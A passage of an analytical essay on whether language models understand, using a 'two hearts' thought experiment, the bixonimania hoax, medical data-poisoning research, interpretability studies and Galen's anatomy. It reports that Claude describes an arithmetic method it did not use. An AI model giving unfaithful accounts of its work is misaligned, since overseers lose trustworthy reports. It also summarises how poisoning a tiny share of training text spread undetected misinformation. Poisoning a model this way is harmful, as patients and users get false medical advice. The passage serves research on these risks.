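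The user's prompt may also have contributed. Some of the answers were to questions that named bixonimania and so presupposed that it exists. Copilot's remark that the disease is intriguing and relatively rare adds very little to what such a question implies, so a model could have produced it without any information about the disease. Gemini's mention of blue light is somewhat better evidence of an outside source, since the name does not suggest light, but some of the team's questions already mentioned blue light.

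The figure of one in 90,000 is more revealing, because a chatbot would be unlikely to arrive at it by chance. It very probably came from the team's own texts, but the reports don't show whether the chatbot got it from training or from a web search.

By March 2026 training had become a more realistic explanation. The blog posts, both preprints and the Cureus article had been on the web for well over a year, long enough for new models to have learned from them. Osmanovic Thunström thinks the citation in a peer-reviewed journal made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real. This is plausible, but she doesn't compare answers from before and after the citation. ChatGPT's change of answer within days is little evidence of a change in its weights, because the same weights can produce different answers when tokens are sampled at random or when web searches return different pages.

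The correct answers in the later retest are also hard to interpret. By then the web contained Nature's report and other articles about the hoax, so a chatbot that searched for "bixonimania" would have found the correction along with the false claim. The retested models may therefore have been no better at recognising a forged paper than those of 2024.

One could separate training from retrieval by asking the same questions of a newer model with web search switched off and an older model whose training text ended before March 2024. If only the newer model gave the figure of one in 90,000, it would almost certainly have learned it in training. Osmanovic Thunström describes no such comparison in the interview. Without one, the experiment shows that an invented disease can appear in chatbots' answers within weeks, but it is weak evidence about the effect of repetition in training.

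### A few documents against none

Osmanovic Thunström had expected the experiment to fail, because there were too few mentions of the disease and she had not run a campaign to spread it. Her team's two blog posts and two preprints were a tiny part of the web, but nobody else had written about bixonimania, so no text contradicted them. A search for the word could only return pages by her team or by people who had relied on those pages.

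The same would hold to some extent in training. A model that matches the frequencies in its training text matches them among sentences on the same subject, so text on tax law or football makes little difference. Nearly every sentence about bixonimania treated it as a real disease. But a model may not learn something it encounters only a few times, as Kalai and colleagues' example of rare birthdays suggests.

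Four documents about people with two hearts would compete with an enormous amount of accurate text about one heart. The invented disease, bixonimania, conflicts with much less of what is known about the body. Skin can change colour for many reasons, so a reader who had never heard of bixonimania could not rule it out from how eyelids work, whereas a second heart would need its own place among the blood vessels. A model's acceptance of bixonimania therefore doesn't show that it would accept an anatomy that contradicts the rest of its training text.

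A careful reader of the full preprint would still have rejected it, because it repeatedly admits to being made up. If the chatbots had the full text as input, their answers failed to take these clear admissions into account. But a web search often supplies only an extract, and the abstract contains no such admission. The abstract does give the wrong wavelengths for blue light, which is a more interesting test because noticing the mistake requires some knowledge of light.

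A controlled experiment gives better evidence of what happens when false medical text has to compete with accurate text. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Nature Medicine, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues trained models from scratch on ordinary text mixed with medical misinformation. In one experiment they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with false text about vaccines. The resulting model produced 4.8% more harmful content than one trained on the original text. Standard medical benchmarks did not detect the corruption, because the corrupted models scored as well as the others.

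The two models differed in their training text, so the difference in their answers must have come through the weights. The false text made up 0.001% of all the training text but a larger share of the text about vaccines, since most of the training text has nothing to do with them. If, for illustration, one token in 10,000 concerned vaccines, the false text would be a tenth as long as all the text on the subject. The result is therefore compatible with the view that a model roughly follows the proportions of true and false text on each subject.

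The experiment supports the two-hearts argument only in part. Accurate text about vaccines did not fully cancel the effect of the false text, but harmful statements increased by 4.8%, which is far from always repeating the falsehood. The models had at most four billion parameters, and the experiment did not test whether a model would reason from one false claim to another.

### The "basilar ganglia"

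Med-Gemini, a family of models that Google adapted for medicine, has probably come closer than any other well-known medical model to inventing a second heart. The 2024 paper introducing it included a brain scan report in which the model diagnosed an "old left basilar ganglia infarct". An infarct is tissue that died when its blood supply failed, but there are no basilar ganglia. The Verge's *Google's healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025) reported that a neurologist, Bryan Moore, had spotted the error and that Google had corrected its blog post but not the paper.

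Two real names resemble the false one. The basal ganglia are groups of nerve cells deep in the brain that help control movement, and the basilar artery supplies blood to the brainstem. Both often appear in text about strokes. Since a language model builds a phrase one token at a time, it could easily begin with one name and finish with the other. Google said that "basilar" is a common transcription error for "basal" and that the model had learned it from its training data.

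If Google is right, the model took this falsehood from its training text, and repetition probably helped. But the model may have learned only a wrong spelling. A doctor who always wrote "basilar ganglia" for "basal ganglia" could still know where they are and what they do.

To test whether the error goes beyond spelling, one could ask the model to list the parts of the brain, describe what the basilar ganglia do, and explain how they differ from the basal ganglia. If the model had learned of an extra structure, it would consistently list both and give them different places or functions. If it had only confused two names, it would describe the basal ganglia under either name or correct the phrase. The single phrase in the report fits both possibilities, but confused names are the simpler explanation.

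Such an error can still do harm, because strokes in the basal ganglia and in the area supplied by the basilar artery may need different treatment. This error is also unlikely to be the only one. ECRI, an organisation that studies patient safety, found in a 2026 report on health technology hazards that chatbots had invented anatomy, according to Legal Insurrection's *Bixonimania* (2026). Without the individual answers, one can't tell whether the chatbots had confused names or had consistently described body parts that don't exist.

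### Invented details in the user's question

A falsehood can also reach an answer entirely through the prompt. In *Multi-model assurance analysis*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 short descriptions of patients and put one invented detail into each, such as a laboratory test, physical sign or disease. They gave the descriptions to six language models, whose answers repeated or elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions.

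The researchers then told the models to use only clinically validated information and to acknowledge uncertainty. The average rate across the models fell from 66% to 44%, and the rate for GPT-4o, which did best, fell from 53% to 23%. Making the models always pick the most probable token did not significantly improve the results, so random choice of tokens was not the main cause.

The instruction did not identify the false detail. If GPT-4o elaborated on far fewer invented details after a general warning, it must already have been able to treat many of them as doubtful, so its usual answers understated what it could do. Similarly, a person filling in a form with a misprinted question might answer as best they could and mention the misprint only if asked to look for errors.

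An invented test is also easier to accept than a second heart. Medicine has thousands of tests and syndromes, and no doctor knows them all, so an unfamiliar name could be real. Descriptions that contradicted basic physiology would be more relevant to the two-hearts argument. If a chatbot had learned from accurate text that people have only one heart, and still discussed treatment for a patient's second heart, it would have failed to use knowledge that it had.

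The style of the false text also seems to matter. According to ΤΟ ΒΗΜΑ, Mahmud Omar, the lead author, told journalists in 2026 that language models are more likely to elaborate on false information when it resembles a medical paper than a social media post. This would be a reasonable response if a model had learned which kinds of text are usually reliable, and it would make a forged preprint more effective than a blog post at misleading models. But the model would be responding to how the text looks, and an abstract and a list of references don't make a claim about the body more likely to be possible.

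### Counting legs that should not be there

Chatbots can also make the opposite mistake and give the usual anatomy when the input shows something else. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) edited pictures of familiar animals to add a leg, so that a bird had three and a mammal had five. They then asked five models that take both pictures and text to count the legs. The models were right 2.12% of the time on average, and 94.14% of the wrong answers gave the animal's normal number of legs.

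Vo and colleagues conclude that the models relied mostly on memorised knowledge instead of properly inspecting the picture. The models also did poorly on most of the other tasks, which included altered logos, flags and chess pieces. In these cases, knowledge that was true of the ordinary object led to a false answer about the one in the picture.

The corresponding case for the human body would be a model that learned from accurate text, received a scan altered to show two hearts, and reported one. If a model had learned from text that said people have two hearts, we might expect it to report two hearts on an ordinary scan. This would fit the critics' view that a model repeats what its training text made probable, even when it has evidence about the actual body. It would also make a false claim harder to correct, because showing the model a picture might not help.

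A model that tried to count the legs but missed the added one would also give the usual number, so the 94.14% figure does not by itself show that the model was recalling that number. Vo and colleagues report that accuracy was lowest for birds, at 1.01%, and suggest that their thin legs may be harder to detect. Testing models on pictures of imaginary animals with no usual number of legs would help distinguish recall from failure to detect the added leg. If the models counted those legs correctly, difficulty detecting legs would be unlikely to explain their failures with familiar animals.

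The five models date from May 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may count better. *CounterCount* (2026) also examines how prior knowledge influences the way such models count.

A chatbot can accept an invented laboratory test from a user and yet disregard an extra leg in a picture, perhaps because of what the models had learned beforehand. Their training text contained nothing about the invented test but a great deal about animals with two or four legs. If this explanation is right, a model trained on ordinary text would be more likely to correct a user who mentioned a second heart than one who mentioned bixonimania in April 2024.

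## What a model has learned inside when it generalises

A model that answers "ten" for the room of five people may have learned to multiply the number of people by the number of hearts each has, or it may have learned many narrower associations that happen to give ten in this case. The answer alone doesn't show which. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, try to find out by examining a network's activations, the numbers its units produce while it processes an input. They have made the most progress with small networks that learn a single task, because they know in advance what a correct rule or map for that task would look like.

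### Adding hours on a clock

On a twelve-hour clock, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, so 9 + 5 = 2. This is addition modulo 12, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the ordinary sum by 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers to add. The main network trained on 30% of them, and the researchers kept the rest for testing. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 8 comes between 7 and 9.

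The network soon answered every training sum correctly but did badly on the others. At this stage it worked like LOOK-UP, the table of measured falls, which has no entry for a new case. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. AI researchers call this kind of late, sudden improvement grokking. It depended on weight decay, a penalty on large weights that shrinks the weights a little at every training step. Without any such penalty, the networks only memorised the training sums.

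Nanda and colleagues analysed the weights and found that the trained network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. On a twelve-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so nine plus five is 270 degrees plus 150 degrees. The total, 420 degrees, is one full turn plus 60 degrees, which puts the hand at two o'clock. Because a full turn brings the hand back to where it was, this method needs no separate step to find the remainder.

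The network stores an angle as a cosine and a sine, which together fix a point on a circle. If the clock has P hours, each hour can turn the hand by the angle w = 360° × k/P, where k is a whole number. For a sum a + b, the network computes cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), and combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) × cos(wb) − sin(wa) × sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) × cos(wb) + cos(wa) × sin(wb)

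It then gives every possible answer c a score:

score(c) = cos(w(a + b − c))

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the correct answer gets the highest score. For 9 + 5 on the twelve-hour clock with k = 1, the correct answer, 2, scores 1 because 9 + 5 − 2 is twelve hours, a full turn. The answers 1 and 3 score almost as high, at 0.87. The network widens this gap by adding up the scores for several values of k. With k = 5, each hour turns the hand by 150 degrees, so the correct answer still scores 1 but the answers 1 and 3 score −0.87. The two scores add up to 2 for the correct answer and at most 1 for any other. The network for 113 hours used five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

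To check that they had not read a neat method into a complicated set of numbers, the researchers altered the network. Its performance fell to chance when they removed the five values of k from its computations, and improved slightly when they removed all the others. They also replaced the network's scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines. This lowered the loss on the test sums, so the formula predicted the answers better than the network did.

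The sudden rise in accuracy was misleading, because the rotation circuit had developed gradually while the network was still getting most unseen sums wrong. A circuit is the part of a network that carries out a particular computation. Accuracy jumped later, when weight decay removed the memorised answers. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise describes a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit within the same network, and attributes the change to the generalising circuit being more efficient. A network that generalises may therefore contain both memorised answers and a general method for a time.

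Training can also produce solutions other than rotation. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier researchers found that networks trained with different settings learned qualitatively different circuits for the same sums. A perfect score on modular addition therefore doesn't show which circuit a network has learned.

### Whether the network understands addition

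After training, the network is closer to EQUATION than to LOOK-UP. It has learned a method that covers all the sums from fewer than a third of them, and the circle inside it has the same structure as clock arithmetic, where counting far enough leads back to the start. This is an excellent example for someone with a model-based account of understanding.

The network does less well on an ability-based account of understanding. It completes every sum of one form, but it can't subtract, add three numbers or work out when a five-hour journey ends, because it has no inputs or outputs for these tasks. We would expect a child who understood clock arithmetic to manage at least some of them. If the network understands anything, it understands addition modulo 113, not hours or quantities.

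A compact rule can also be false, like the one that fits the doubled distances of falling objects. Suppose someone trained the same kind of network on sums that were all one too high, so that 9 + 5 = 3 on the twelve-hour clock. The rotation method would work equally well with an extra turn of one hour, and the network would probably learn that version. An interpretability researcher who found the circuit could rule out memorising, but would have to compare the answers with real clocks to discover the error.

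Researchers can also miss a rule that a model has learned, and see only a patchwork, if they have not found the right way to describe it. Networks that learn multiplication modulo a prime number generalise too, but earlier analyses found a jumble of frequencies instead of a few clear ones, which suggested a less orderly method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the jumble to the analysis, which suited addition but not multiplication. A suitable analysis shows that the network uses exponents to turn multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is the same as 3² and 6 is the same as 3³, so 2 × 6 is the same as 3⁵, which is 243 and leaves a remainder of 5. To multiply, the network adds the exponents 2 and 3, again as rotations.

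### A board in the activations

Modular addition has one fixed rule, but a model of a game also has to keep track of a changing situation. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show which colour is on each square.

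In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a language model called Othello-GPT on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The model saw only lists of squares, such as C5 followed by D6, and never the rules or a board. On new games, its most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To check whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another model without any game that opened with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That model still made illegal moves only 0.02% of the time when tested on the full range of games.

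The researchers then tried to read the board from the model's activations with simple classifiers called probes, which labelled each square as black, white or empty. The best probes were wrong for 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe on an untrained network was wrong for at least 25.4%, so most of the information came from training the network, not from the probes' own computation.

A model might represent the state of an Othello board without using it to predict moves. To test this, Li and colleagues altered the model's activations partway through a computation until a probe, which reads the board state from those activations, showed a different disc on one square. They then let the model continue. If it used the board state, its predictions should match the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, the predictions had an average of 0.12 errors when compared with those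 moves, against 2.68 when the researchers left the activations alone. For another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. Training could not have included those boards, so remembering sequences of moves is a poor explanation for this result.

These probes were small neural networks. Simpler linear probes, which only compute a weighted sum of the activations, were wrong for at least 20% of squares. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that Othello-GPT stores whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" identified the state of the board almost perfectly. The paper also reports that the model seemed to rely less on the board in the last moves of a game, perhaps because simpler rules are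 enough when few squares remain.

Larger models give similar results. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that they could match the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy, and that these features were very similar across models.

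The training games matter as well. Li and colleagues also trained a model on about 110,000 games by expert players. Its rate of illegal moves was higher, at 5.17%, and the best probes misclassified 9.4% of board squares. Experts avoid most legal moves, so their games contain less information about the rules, and this training set also had far fewer games.

### Directions through Manhattan

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes navigation models that passed similar tests but had learned much less. The researchers represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 stretches of street, and used the start and end points of real taxi rides. The training data did not include a map. Each example gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions leading from one to the other.

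One model learned from the shortest routes through the city. A second learned from routes that would be shortest if traffic slowed some streets, and a third learned from random routes. All three gave valid directions for 96% to 99% of new pairs of start and destination. The first found the shortest route in 97% of cases. Linear probes could also identify the current intersection from the models' activations with at least 91% accuracy.

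Vafa and colleagues argue that a model's ability to produce legal next steps is weak evidence that it has learned a correct map. Their example is a variant of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that keeps no record of the board and picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

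The researchers therefore looked more than one step ahead. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the driver's options from there are identical, so a model with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after either route. The researchers tested whether the models did this. They also tested how the models handled detours by sometimes replacing a model's chosen turn with a random legal one.

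| Training routes | Intersection read correctly by a probe | Same continuations after two routes to the same place | Valid routes without detours | Valid routes with a 10% chance of a detour at each turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 10% | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest with traffic | 92% | 5% | 96% | 3% |
| Random | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

Even a 1% chance of a detour at each turn reduced the first model's share of valid routes from 99% to 69%, although a route to the destination always remained. A person with a street map could easily have found one. But the first model was trained only on shortest routes, so its training data contained no journeys that continued after a wrong turn. Some of its failures may come from this gap in the data and not from an incorrect map.

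The researchers also reconstructed the map implied by a model's directions. They started from the real intersections and added a false street only when the model's directions couldn't otherwise be followed. The reconstructed map included streets that ran in impossible directions and would have needed flyovers across other streets. Random errors could also produce false streets, so the researchers made a comparison map from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate. The comparison map looked much more like Manhattan, which suggests that the model's mistakes weren't just random errors.

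The best-known version of this map came from the model trained on random routes, which coped best with detours. It still gave valid directions in 74% of cases when there was a 75% chance of a detour at every turn. A model with an incoherent map is therefore not necessarily fragile in practice. This one may have known most intersections well but had a poor grasp of how they fit together.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in Othello when they ran their own tests on the two models that Li and colleagues had trained. Both models had passed the older tests. The one trained on random games did well on the new tests and played nearly perfectly when forced into unexpected moves. The one trained on expert games usually treated openings differently even when they led to the same board, and it failed immediately after a forced move. Whether a language model learns the board seems to depend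 heavily on how varied its training games are.

A chatbot can be tested with two descriptions of the same situation, much as a navigation model can be tested with two routes to the same intersection. In one such test, language models were given statements about who sits in which of three seats, for example that one person is two seats away from another. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose statements fixed the whole arrangement. But when two different sets of statements left the same arrangements possible, it treated the same further statements as possible in only 21% of cases. Newer models may be more consistent.

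In the two-hearts example, a tester might tell a model in one question that a patient's left heart has stopped, and in another that only the right heart is still beating. A model with a coherent picture of a body with two hearts should draw the same conclusions from both, but one that had learned separate phrases about each heart might not. The second model would still answer "ten" just as reliably when asked how many hearts are in a room of five people.

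### Orbits without gravity

Kepler could predict planets' positions from geometric patterns, such as their elliptical orbits. Newton later explained these patterns with laws of motion and gravitation that also applied to many other things. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a transformer that predicts orbits well also learns something like Newton's mechanics.

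Researchers trained a model with 109 million parameters on simulated solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets. The training data contained 10 million sequences of planetary positions, totalling 20 billion tokens. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

The force between a planet and its sun follows from their masses and the distance between them:

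F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance and G is a constant. The researchers finetuned the model to predict this force, on the assumption that a model which already used Newton's mechanics would need only a few examples. They began with our own solar system and gave it the correct force for 1% of the observations. Its other predictions were poor.

In a larger experiment with about 10,000 solar systems, researchers used symbolic regression, a method that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, to find what law the model's predictions followed. They got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which leaves out distance. The search was capable of finding the correct law, because it did so in all five samples when applied to the predictions of a simple method that was given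 the true masses, positions and velocities.

A planet much lighter than its sun follows nearly the same path whatever its mass, so the path alone does not reveal the force on it. To make the test fair without requiring the model to guess the mass, Vafa and colleagues included two correct force values for each test system in the finetuning data. Only the distance changes within a system, so the model could in principle have worked out the other forces from these two values. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion, and again did not recover Newton's law.

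Despite this result, the orbit model may have learned more than a list of positions. It was pretrained to predict where planets go, and Kepler's patterns are enough for that. The researchers tested for Newton's mechanics, so they could have missed something like Kepler's ellipses. The model generalised very well to orbits in solar systems it had never seen, but badly to a new question about those orbits.

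In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2023), Lemos and colleagues used a different kind of network, with Newton's laws of motion built into its design, to recover his law of gravitation from orbital data. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) revisits why the transformer failed, and treats inductive biases as a guide to which world model a network learns. On this view, the failure is partly due to the network's design and need not apply to every system that learns by prediction.

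The 2025 experiments on Othello suggest that the models had learned which moves were legal more reliably than they had learned the board itself. When Vafa and colleagues finetuned a model to output the whole board, its board was often wrong but had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. Two different boards can allow the same next moves, and training to predict moves does little to make a model distinguish them. Other tests confirmed that the models tended to confuse such boards. This may explain how a model can represent the board well enough for most purposes and still get parts of it wrong.

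Chatbots are trained to predict sequences, but they have also read about gravity. In a smaller test, the researchers gave three models from the first half of 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of a planet at 450 times and the size of the force at ten of them. The models had to fill in the other force values, and most of their predictions were poor. The prompt described the planet and the sun but did not identify these values as forces. A chatbot could therefore have failed because it didn't recognise them, even if it could apply Newton's law when asked to.

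### How Claude adds, and how it explains it

Large chatbots are much harder to analyse than a network that only adds, but researchers at Anthropic have traced some computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller commercial models. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model adds 36 and 59. It uses two paths at the same time. One estimates the total, and the other determines the last digit exactly, because 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5. If the first path places the total between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

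When asked how it got 95, Claude describes the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, write down the 5, carry the 1 and add the tens. This method is correct, but the model didn't use it. In a summary for general readers, Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations but had to develop its own way of doing the sums. People can also describe a textbook method when they used a different one, so the mismatch doesn't show that Claude fails to understand addition. It does make the model's explanations unreliable evidence of how it reached an answer. A two-hearts model might correctly explain that five times two is ten, even if it had got "ten" in some other way.

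Claude's method combines a table with a rule. The path for the last digit needs only the hundred combinations of two digits, and the approximate path adds the information that the last digits leave out. Schoolchildren also memorise the sums of single digits and combine them by a rule. In *Arithmetic without algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues say that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a collection of simple rules that each apply to some cases. If the collection covers every case, its answers will be as good as those of a single general rule. The collection is more likely to fail on unusual inputs, where fewer of its rules apply.

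### Three kinds of understanding

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) use such findings to argue that language models can have some understanding. They too see understanding as a grasp of connections and divide it into three tiers according to what a model connects.

Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of the same thing. One example comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, where researchers found a feature (a direction in the space of activations) for the Golden Gate Bridge. It responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. The feature therefore influenced the model's output as well as responding to its input.

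State-of-the-world understanding connects such features into facts. A model can store fixed facts in its weights, such as the Golden Gate Bridge's location in San Francisco, but it has to update facts that change while it is working. At the highest tier, principled understanding, the model no longer relies on separate facts because it has learned a compact circuit for the principle that connects them.

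The network that adds on a clock belongs in the highest tier, though only for that narrow subject. Beckmann and Queloz place Othello-GPT in the middle tier because it updates its representation of the board after every move. They also think it treats the board as a connected system, since the version trained on expert games takes account of squares far from the next move. But that is the version that failed when forced into unexpected moves. Attention to distant squares may help a model predict expert play without making its representation of the board reliable.

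The navigation models fit only partly into the middle tier, because they usually represent where the driver is but do not reliably represent how that place connects to others. The orbit model tracks changing positions very accurately, which also suggests the middle tier, and shows no sign of the principle Newton discovered. Claude's method of addition is harder to place. A feature that responds to any pair of numbers ending in 6 and 9 is a simple concept, and the two paths together cover many sums compactly, but they are less unified than rotation on a circle.

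As these placements show, the tiers describe mechanisms for particular tasks, not whole models. Beckmann and Queloz expect a single model to combine sophisticated mechanisms with memorised phrases and shortcuts.

### Structures that a model does not use or grasp

A probe shows that information can be extracted from a network, but not that the network uses it. Vafa and colleagues (2025) point out that a probe may be able to read several different versions of the world from the same activations, even though the model uses only one. For example, a probe could read the current intersection from their earlier navigation models in more than 90% of cases, but two of the three models rarely allowed the same continuations after different routes to the same intersection.

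Beckmann and Queloz discuss a similar objection. A climate model simulates winds and temperatures, and an expert can find jet streams in its output even though no variable in the program stands for a jet stream. Nobody would say the climate model understands jet streams. Perhaps the Othello board is present in Othello-GPT only in the sense that an expert can find it there.

They give three replies. Linear probes can read the board, so the information is in a simple form. The directions for neighbouring squares lie close together, so their arrangement resembles the board. And changing the represented board changes the model's moves in the way the rules require. The first two replies concern how the information is arranged, which doesn't establish that the model uses it. Li and colleagues also found a weak trace of the board's layout with probes on an untrained network, so the method may produce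 some of the resemblance by itself. The third reply is much stronger because it tests how changes to the represented board affect the model's moves.

A system can use information without understanding it. A thermostat uses a temperature reading, and changing the reading changes the heating, but few people would conclude that the thermostat understands heat. Othello-GPT differs in that it combines information about many squares and applies it to boards that could never occur in a game. This difference is important to someone who thinks that understanding consists of representing and using such connections. Searle would consider Othello-GPT only a more complicated thermostat.

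If a model has been trained on the false claim that people have two hearts, researchers could look for an internal representation of the number of hearts that also influences its answers about pulses, transplants and cardiac arrest. If changing that representation from two to one changed all of these answers to match, the model would have connected the false claim to what it had learned about the rest of the body. If only the stated number changed, the model would have learned the phrase "two hearts" but little about what a second heart would do.

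## Does accepting an impossible anatomy show a lack of understanding?

The two-hearts argument moves from what a model would accept to what it understands. Written out in full, it has two premises and a conclusion:

- Acceptance premise: if enough of its training text stated that every human being has two hearts, the model would accept the claim.
- Rejection premise: anything that understood the human body would reject the claim, however much text repeated it.
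- Conclusion: the model does not understand the human body.

The premise that a model would accept an impossible anatomy is reasonably well supported for pretrained models, since Krestnikov's models learned coherent errors about as readily as correct solutions. It is less certain when accurate text surrounds the false claim.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion applies only to the model that learned from the false text, not to a chatbot that learned from accurate text. A cardiologist who had only ever read false textbooks would probably believe that people have two hearts, but nobody infers from this that real cardiologists don't understand the heart. Anyone who learns from evidence would have believed something else if the evidence had been different, and a learner who would have believed that people have one heart regardless of what it read would be right only by luck.

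A critic could instead take a model that has already learned accurate anatomy and train it further on false documents. The rejection premise is most plausible in this case, because it concerns somebody who already understands. But further training changes the model's weights directly. If a drug made a cardiologist believe that people have two hearts, this would not show that she had never understood the circulation. Putting the false claim into the prompt is more like telling the cardiologist about it, but would not test the effect of repetition in training.

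### What the learner has to go on

Whether someone who understands would reject a second heart depends on what other evidence they have. Suppose that all the text agrees on two hearts, even in its accounts of pulses and transplants. A learner confined to this library has no body to compare it with. The effect of reading it follows from probability theory:

odds after reading = odds before reading × P(text if people have two hearts) / P(text if people have one heart)

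Suppose the learner starts out thinking that people are 100 times as likely to have one heart as two. It then reads a library in which thousands of writers say that people have two. Such a library is much more likely to exist if the claim is true, because otherwise all those writers must have made the same mistake. If it is 1,000 times as likely, the odds after reading are 10 to 1 in favour of two hearts. The learner has then accepted a falsehood by reasoning well, so accepting it can't be evidence against understanding.

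Understanding how blood circulates isn't enough to rule out a second heart. An octopus has three hearts, and surgeons have sometimes connected a donor heart beside a patient's own and left both beating. People learned that humans normally have one heart by examining bodies, and a learner that has only false reports of what they found can't work it out from the principles of blood flow.

The case is different if the false number appears among accurate descriptions of the body. Suppose most sentences about the number of hearts give it as two, but accounts of surgery still describe a machine that pumps all the blood because the patient's only heart has stopped. A reader who connected these passages would notice the conflict. If a model said that five people in a room have ten hearts, described the operation correctly and never connected the two, it would seem to have learned separate pieces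 of text about the heart, and this does count against its understanding of the circulation.

Accepting an impossible anatomy would still not be conclusive evidence that a model lacks understanding. A pretrained model predicts what writers will say, so it may give "two" a high probability because writers keep giving that number, even if it has also learned accurate physiology. A person might also reasonably trust hundreds of anatomists over their own inference from a description of surgery.

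A claim can also contradict itself, for example that everyone has two hearts and nobody has more than one. No anatomy could fit this description, so a learner needs no outside evidence to reject it. Accepting it would be the clearest sign that something was wrong, but it is unclear what accepting it would involve. A room of five people would have to contain ten hearts and also no more than five. A model could repeat the claim but could not consistently extend it to new cases.

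This is a problem for the two-hearts argument, which started from the observation that a model could generalise from a falsehood. A model can extend a falsehood smoothly to new cases only if the falsehood is coherent, and the more completely the text fits it, the harder it is for any reader to detect. The argument is strongest when a coherent claim conflicts with other things the model has learned. In that case, how the model handles the conflict is better evidence of whether it understands than its answer of "ten".

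### Galen's network of arteries

For more than a thousand years, doctors believed in a part of the human brain that does not exist. The Greek physician Galen (c. 129–216) taught that a network of fine arteries lay at the base of the brain. Later anatomists called it the rete mirabile, or "marvellous network". Galen had dissected various animals but no human bodies. Parent (2019) explains in *Berengario da Carpi and the Renaissance of Brain Anatomy* that Galen believed the network turned a "vital spirit" in the blood into an "animal spirit", which collected in the brain's cavities and flowed through hollow nerves to produce movement and sensation.

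Mondino de' Liuzzi helped to revive human dissection in Bologna, and his manual of about 1316 included detailed instructions for dissecting the network. According to *Mondino de Luzzi*, a biographical article, universities across Europe used this manual for at least two centuries. Students therefore learned the error from their dissection manual.

Berengario da Carpi, a surgeon who also taught in Bologna, was the first to doubt the network. He wrote in 1521 that he had dissected more than a hundred heads almost solely to find it. In one test he pushed a thin rod down through the large arteries that rise towards the brain. If the arteries had divided into a fine net above the base of the skull, as Galen described, the net would have stopped the rod, but the rod went straight through to the bone. Berengario concluded that Galen had imagined the network and that later writers had relied on his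 opinion.

He kept the rest of the theory. He still believed in animal spirit and decided that the small arteries of the pia mater, a membrane around the brain, produced it. Other anatomists still accepted the network itself. Andreas Vesalius, the most famous anatomist of the Renaissance, drew it in 1538, then five years later denied that it existed in humans. He admitted that he had used sheep or oxen to show it in his public lectures.

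Galen also described pores in the wall between the two halves of the heart. They do not exist either, but *Milestones in Understanding Pulmonary Circulation* notes that even Leonardo da Vinci drew them. When Vesalius pointed out such errors, his former teacher Jacques Dubois replied that Galen had been right and human anatomy must have changed since then.

In 1538, Vesalius accepted a false claim about the blood supply of the brain because respected books repeated it, although he could examine bodies himself. It would be odd to conclude that he understood nothing about anatomy, so the rejection premise is too strong for people, at least as a claim about the whole human body. A critic can reasonably say that he did not yet understand the brain's blood supply. By the same reasoning, a two-hearts model misunderstands one part of the body, which is a much weaker conclusion than the original.

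The comparison has limits. Sheep and oxen do have the network, and Galen had wrongly extended a true observation about animals to humans. A few extra arteries at the base of the brain also conflict with less of what an anatomist knows than a second heart would.

### Repetition and people who know better

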